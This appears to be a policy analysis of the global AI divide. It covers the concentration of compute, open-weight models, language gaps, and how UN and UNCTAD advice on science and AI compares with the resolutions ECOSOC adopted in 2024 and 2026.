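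National totals also don't show who owns the machines. In 2024 Microsoft announced investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $2.2 billion in Malaysia for cloud and AI infrastructure. The resulting data centres count towards those countries' totals, although Microsoft decides who may use them and at what price. The United Nations panel reports that three companies further up the supply chain each have at least 80% of their markets: ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. Even the United States depends on foreign companies for two of these three steps.

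Figures on AI use are much weaker. The panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week and that the global South lags far behind the North in adoption, but it doesn't compare countries' rates of use. UNCTAD's staff cite a 2024 survey in which 72% of large businesses used AI, but admit that systematic evidence from developing countries is lacking. This gap is serious because many governments care more about whether their farmers and nurses benefit from AI than about where the chips are.

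### Using AI without building it

The best argument against worrying about concentration is that most countries don't need to build advanced AI, just as nearly all countries have air travel though few make aircraft. A government can rent computing power, pay for access to a foreign model, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the best closed ones, and a hospital or a farm advisory service can do a great deal with them.

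The United Nations panel gives examples that support this view. Developers in the global South have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and read medical images. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked because an existing care network treated the patients identified by the screening, so a country without such a network would gain more from clinics than from a national supercomputer.

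Open-weight models also give users some independence. Users can keep sensitive data in the country, and the developer can't withdraw a model they have already downloaded. Rented computing power and paid access to closed models guarantee neither.

A delay of some months matters more in computer security, where attackers and defenders can use the same technology. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which could find serious flaws in widely used software, to selected organisations. Those organisations could start repairing their systems while everyone else waited for access.

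A ministry that downloads a large model for free must still pay for specialised chips or a cloud contract, engineers, and reliable electricity. UNCTAD's staff note that over 90% of people have access to electricity, but a household connection does not provide the steady, affordable supply that a data centre needs. Small countries may find it cheaper to rent computing power than to build it, but renting makes them depend on a foreign company's prices and its home government's export rules.

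Language gaps are harder to close with money alone. Models that cover dozens of languages work well in only a few of them, and recent studies cited by the United Nations panel find that the gap is not narrowing. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and "smallpox" into "syphilis". Local developers can work on such errors if a model is open-weight, but they also need good Tigrinya data and people who can test the results.

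Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Local developers who adapt an open-weight model can weaken its safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and the original developer cannot see how people use it.

Open-weight models also leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers for the next model. Users can adapt the published parameters, but they usually lack the data and computing power to repeat the training, and the company that published the model has no duty to publish its successor. Mistral in France, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and projects in India, Japan and South Korea offer some alternatives, but their developers still need chips from the same few manufacturers.

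## What governments were advised to do and what they agreed to

In its February 2026 report on AI, the UN advised developing countries to test new rules on a small scale, clarify who can patent an invention made with AI, and build better data sets. Governments left most of these measures out of the resolutions they negotiated that April. They did agree that concentrated technological capacity and market power need tackling, which is not among the report's recommendations. The advice and the agreed text had also differed in 2024, when the Commission discussed scientific cooperation.

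### The 2024 advice on scientific cooperation

*Global cooperation in science, technology and innovation for development* (2024), a United Nations paper by UNCTAD staff, divides a country's capacity for science and technology into four areas. Strategic planning sets goals and rules. "Enablers" are the infrastructure and skills that the other three depend on, such as reliable electricity and trained engineers. Research and development produces knowledge and prototypes, and innovation turns them into products and better ways of working. A country can be strong in research and still gain little, because many promising results never reach the market.

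The staff argue for cooperation mainly because most countries can't build the scientific capacity they need soon enough on their own. Low- and middle-income countries spend 0.53% of GDP on research and development, against a world average of 2.63%. The first figure presumably leaves out China, a middle-income country that spends far more.

UNCTAD's *Global cooperation in science, technology and innovation for development* (2024), a longer version of the official report, was published after the April 2024 session. It adds a claim missing from the official report, that a few closely connected organisations dominate the world's science networks. It cites a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues for this but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but governments would need to know which organisations dominate which fields before they could do much about it.

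Two of the report's examples show different ways of running a joint project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, works on open data and makes decisions by consensus among its member states. CGIAR, a network for agricultural research, has over 3,000 partners in nearly 90 countries and lets national partners lead the work so that it addresses their priorities. CGIAR is the more useful model for poorer countries, since CERN's members are mostly European states that can afford to fund it.

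The report ends with 21 suggestions, seven each for member states, the international community and the Commission. Many are general, but two would be easy to check. One is to spend a larger share of aid on science, and the other is to agree on common reporting standards for technology transfer (passing on equipment, designs and know-how). Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, developed countries must give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Their governments report on this every year, but in such different formats that the reports are hard to compare.

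Aid from the main donor countries came to $204 billion in 2022. Science received about 1.2% of it, down from a peak of 1.7% in 2019, according to UNCTAD's *Presentation of the SG Report on Global Cooperation* (2024). That is roughly $2.4 billion, about $1 billion less than science would have received at the 2019 share. By comparison, the European Union's research fund, Horizon Europe, has about €95 billion for 2021–2027, or nearly €14 billion a year.

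Neither suggestion appears in the science resolution that ECOSOC adopted in July 2024. Governments did accept the milder ideas of stronger research networks and a shared system for reviewing countries' technology forecasts, but neither clause remained by 2026.

### How AI changes research

The 2026 United Nations report by UNCTAD's staff describes research as a cycle of four stages: finding an idea, investigating it, developing a prototype and putting the result to use. AI can help throughout by collecting and organising papers and data, finding patterns in them, suggesting hypotheses, and simulating experiments before researchers pay to run them. Results from a later stage can then feed back into an earlier one more quickly.

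UNCTAD's *Issues Paper On Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025), the draft behind the report, gives more concrete examples. AI narrowed thousands of chemicals to a handful for scientists to test, including abaucin, a potential antibiotic against a particularly troublesome species of bacteria. In Brazil, a national laboratory and the energy company Petrobras built a system that predicts when the moorings of offshore platforms will fail. It combines environmental data with a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the real structure.

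The official report also covers the risks. Models trained on poor data give poor results, and researchers often can't tell how a model reached its answer. If a company keeps its data or algorithm secret, other scientists can't repeat the work, and errors can spread to studies that build on it. AI may make it easier for people without expertise to create biological hazards. Young scientists who rely heavily on AI may never learn enough to notice its mistakes.

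The evidence on productivity is much weaker than the list of uses suggests. The issues paper took its only measurement of how AI changes researchers' output from a study by Toner-Rodgers that MIT had disowned six months earlier. The same study was the source of its figure that 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their jobs after AI arrived. The paper's other evidence is surveys and a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could double the pace of research and development.

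UNCTAD's staff were right to drop the study from the official report, but they put no other measurement in its place. They kept a remark about expertise and familiarity with AI, for which they now cite a 2024 survey of researchers' knowledge of ChatGPT and attitudes towards it. Such a survey can help explain who adopts a tool, but it can't establish how much more those people discover. The staff rely on a 2023 survey of some 1,600 researchers by the journal *Nature* for evidence of AI's benefits. Many respondents reported faster data processing and savings of time or money. These findings are useful, but the survey is old for such a fast-changing field, and time saved on one task doesn't always lead to more discoveries.

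### What the 2026 report recommends

The United Nations report makes eight recommendations to developing countries:

- adopt a national strategy that covers both AI and science;
- use flexible policy tools, such as regulatory sandboxes;
- adapt intellectual property law to AI;
- use AI in policymaking;
- fund research across disciplines;
- train specialists and inform the public;
- promote ethical AI that reflects local values;
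- produce large, representative data sets.

It asks the international community to support open science, help countries write policies for it, make trade and intellectual property rules more open, provide training and technical help, teach policymakers about AI, and align ethical guidelines. The fourteen recommendations are unranked, and none includes a cost estimate or a deadline.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, before the full rules apply. The regulator sees what goes wrong and adjusts the rules. Brazil's data protection authority has a sandbox for AI, and Kenya has one for communications technology. The staff cite a notice on an American trade website and the Kenyan regulator's own page for these examples, and neither is an evaluation. A sandbox needs officials who understand the product, and the staff say that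 policymakers in developing countries may know little about how researchers use AI.

Patent law generally requires a human inventor, but an AI system may propose a molecule that a chemist then selects and tests. Patent offices have to decide whether the chemist contributed enough to count as the inventor, and how much the applicant must disclose about the AI. China and India have issued guidelines. UNCTAD's staff want other governments to clarify their rules too, but don't recommend a particular one. The choice matters for the AI divide because a lenient rule could help companies with the most compute to file patents on thousands of machine-generated ideas, while a strict one could lead them to keep discoveries secret.

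On data sets, governments were advised both to gather data from many sources, so that AI works for the whole population, and to enforce consent, anonymisation and minimisation. These aims conflict because minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires, whereas developers of general AI systems want as much varied data as they can get. The staff mention South Korea's "data dam", which combines quality guidelines with regulatory reforms, as a programme that balances the two aims. They don't explain how a country with a weak data protection authority could do the same.

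The staff want governments to promote open licensing, which would let anyone use an AI data set without asking permission. They also want governments to promote public access to publicly funded research and provisions on data-sharing under the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement. Open licensing would help universities that can't afford commercial data, but it would also let the largest AI companies use the same data free of charge, which conflicts with the demands for benefit-sharing in the Commission's working group. The staff partly recognise this problem by recommending two sets of principles "wherever possible": FAIR, which makes data easy to find and reuse, and CARE, which gives communities authority over data about them. They don't say which should prevail when a community doesn't want its data reused.

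Shared research infrastructure is the recommendation that most directly addresses the shortage of compute. Countries or institutions pool computers and data and give researchers elsewhere access. The staff name two initiatives, the Global Open Science Cloud and the International Computation and AI Network, but don't say how much computing power either offers or how many researchers from poor countries use it.

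### Advice and agreed text compared

The table compares the AI report's advice with the two resolutions that the Council adopted in July 2026.

| Subject | AI report | Science resolution | World Summit resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Recommended | Only "pilot projects" in general | Absent |
| Patents on AI-assisted inventions | Clarify the rules | Absent | Absent |
| Data for AI | Large, representative data sets with privacy safeguards | Safe and ethical use of data, without naming AI | More access to open training data |
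| Openness | Open licences for AI data sets | Open science and open-source technology | Open AI models and open data as public goods |
| Compute | Access to shared infrastructure | Only digital infrastructure in general | Partnerships to increase access |
| Market power | No recommendation | Absent | Efforts needed to tackle concentration |

None of the 24 recommendations that ECOSOC makes to governments in the science resolution mentions AI, although AI was the year's priority theme. The term appears only in three paragraphs of the preamble and in the title of a panel at which the Commission's gender advisers spoke. The 2024 resolution did not mention AI at all, so this is a small change after a year of work on the subject.

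Phrases such as "frontier technologies" and "emerging technologies" cover AI, but they also cover drones and gene editing, so a ministry could follow every recommendation without doing anything about AI. The text most likely does not name AI because negotiators reuse most of the science text each year and had another resolution in which to address AI.

That other text is the World Summit resolution, ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to* (2026). In paragraph 24 the Council encourages international partnerships to increase access to "open artificial intelligence models and systems, open training data and compute", and to help developing countries train models and acquire skills in high-performance computing. This is the most specific commitment on the AI divide in either resolution, though the Council doesn't specify who should provide the compute,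 how much, or by when.

In paragraph 25 the Council recognises that a fair share in the digital economy depends on tackling "concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The wording repeats paragraph 31 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which governments had adopted four months before the Commission met, and did not come from the AI report. Paragraph 25 names no company, regulator or measure, so a government could cite it in support of merger control or public data centres but is not required to pursue either.

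Still, it goes further than governments did in the 2024 science resolution. UNCTAD's staff had asked them that year to address concentrated power in data markets, but the resolution left this out. On data, ECOSOC recommended only policies for safe and ethical use and robust cybersecurity, and encouraged the Commission to consider a working group. In the 2026 science resolution, governments added privacy, consumer protection and the "economic valorization of data", which means making money from it, but did not say who should receive the money.

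The Commission's Chair described the session in stronger terms than governments used in the science resolution. A statement to a UN forum in May (CSTD, 2026) listed the concentration of technological power among the challenges that participants wanted better governance to address. Zhang told the Council in July that the Commission had emphasised linking AI governance to "capacity-building and equitable access to digital infrastructure". These are fair accounts of the debate, but a government can cite only the resolutions to hold others to an agreement.

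### The dispute over technology transfer

Brazil reserved its position on three passages about the terms of technology transfer in the science resolution because of the qualifiers "voluntary" and "mutually agreed", according to the report of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. In the adopted text, only "mutually agreed" appears in those passages. ECOSOC had already used that phrase in two similar recommendations in 2024.

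The case for the qualifiers is that companies own most of the technology, so governments can't simply promise to hand it over. Companies may also invest less in research, or stay out of a country, if they expect governments to force them to share their technology. A successful transfer usually includes training and advice, which an unwilling owner is unlikely to provide well.

The case against "mutually agreed" terms is that the two sides rarely bargain as equals. If every transfer needs the owner's agreement, the owner can set the price or refuse. International law already allows some exceptions. In June 2022 the World Trade Organization let eligible members produce COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent. UNCTAD's staff cited that decision with approval in the 2024 United Nations report. Diplomats who accept "mutually agreed" in successive resolutions may find it harder to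 argue for such exceptions later.

Both sides have a point, but forcing companies to share technology would probably achieve less for AI than for medicines. A government can authorise a local manufacturer to copy a patented drug. Companies protect closed AI models largely by keeping the trained parameters secret, and a patent licence would not provide those parameters or the chips to run them. Open-weight models and shared compute would help most countries more than changing this wording.

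The United States made a general statement before the Commission adopted the World Summit draft. The Commission's report does not give the statement's contents, so it is unclear which parts of the draft, if any, the United States objected to. The report also mentions no vote, whereas the United States had voted against the previous year's draft.

### Money and the tasks due in 2027

Neither resolution sets up a fund for AI. The UN Secretary-General's paper *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) had presented ways to pay for AI training and skills. Contributions would be voluntary, as the title indicates, and neither resolution mentions the paper.

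UNCTAD reported to the April session on CropWatch, a crop-monitoring programme it runs with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and on a project on science and technology parks for countries including Ghana, Mongolia, Mozambique and Uzbekistan. It also works with Okayama University in Japan to bring young women scientists from developing countries into advanced research. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, aimed to train 10,000 people in AI skills in 2025, about 50 for each UN member state. These programmes provide training, tools and advice, but a university that wants to train its own AI model would still have to find the computing power elsewhere.

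The Commission can next take up financing at its April 2027 session, when an ITU-led task force of UN agencies is due to report on gaps in funding for digital development and make "concrete recommendations". Governments also invited the task force to monitor financial commitments. Its mandate covers all digital development, so it will have to weigh AI against basic internet access, which many of the poorest countries need first.

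The agencies responsible for the World Summit's action lines must also present road maps with measurable targets. Currently, when a government supports an action line, nobody can tell whether it has made progress. Targets would show whether it has, if the agencies set them for results, such as the number of researchers with access to compute, rather than activities, such as the number of workshops held.

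The third task is a review of the statistics. Governments asked the Partnership on Measuring Information and Communications Technology for Development, a group of organisations that compile digital statistics, to consider measuring more than access and connectivity. They want to know who participates in the digital economy, who influences it and what effect it has. The request doesn't mention compute or AI models, but the Partnership could include both. Governments could then start to check whether the partnerships in paragraph 24 are giving developing countries more access to compute and AI models.
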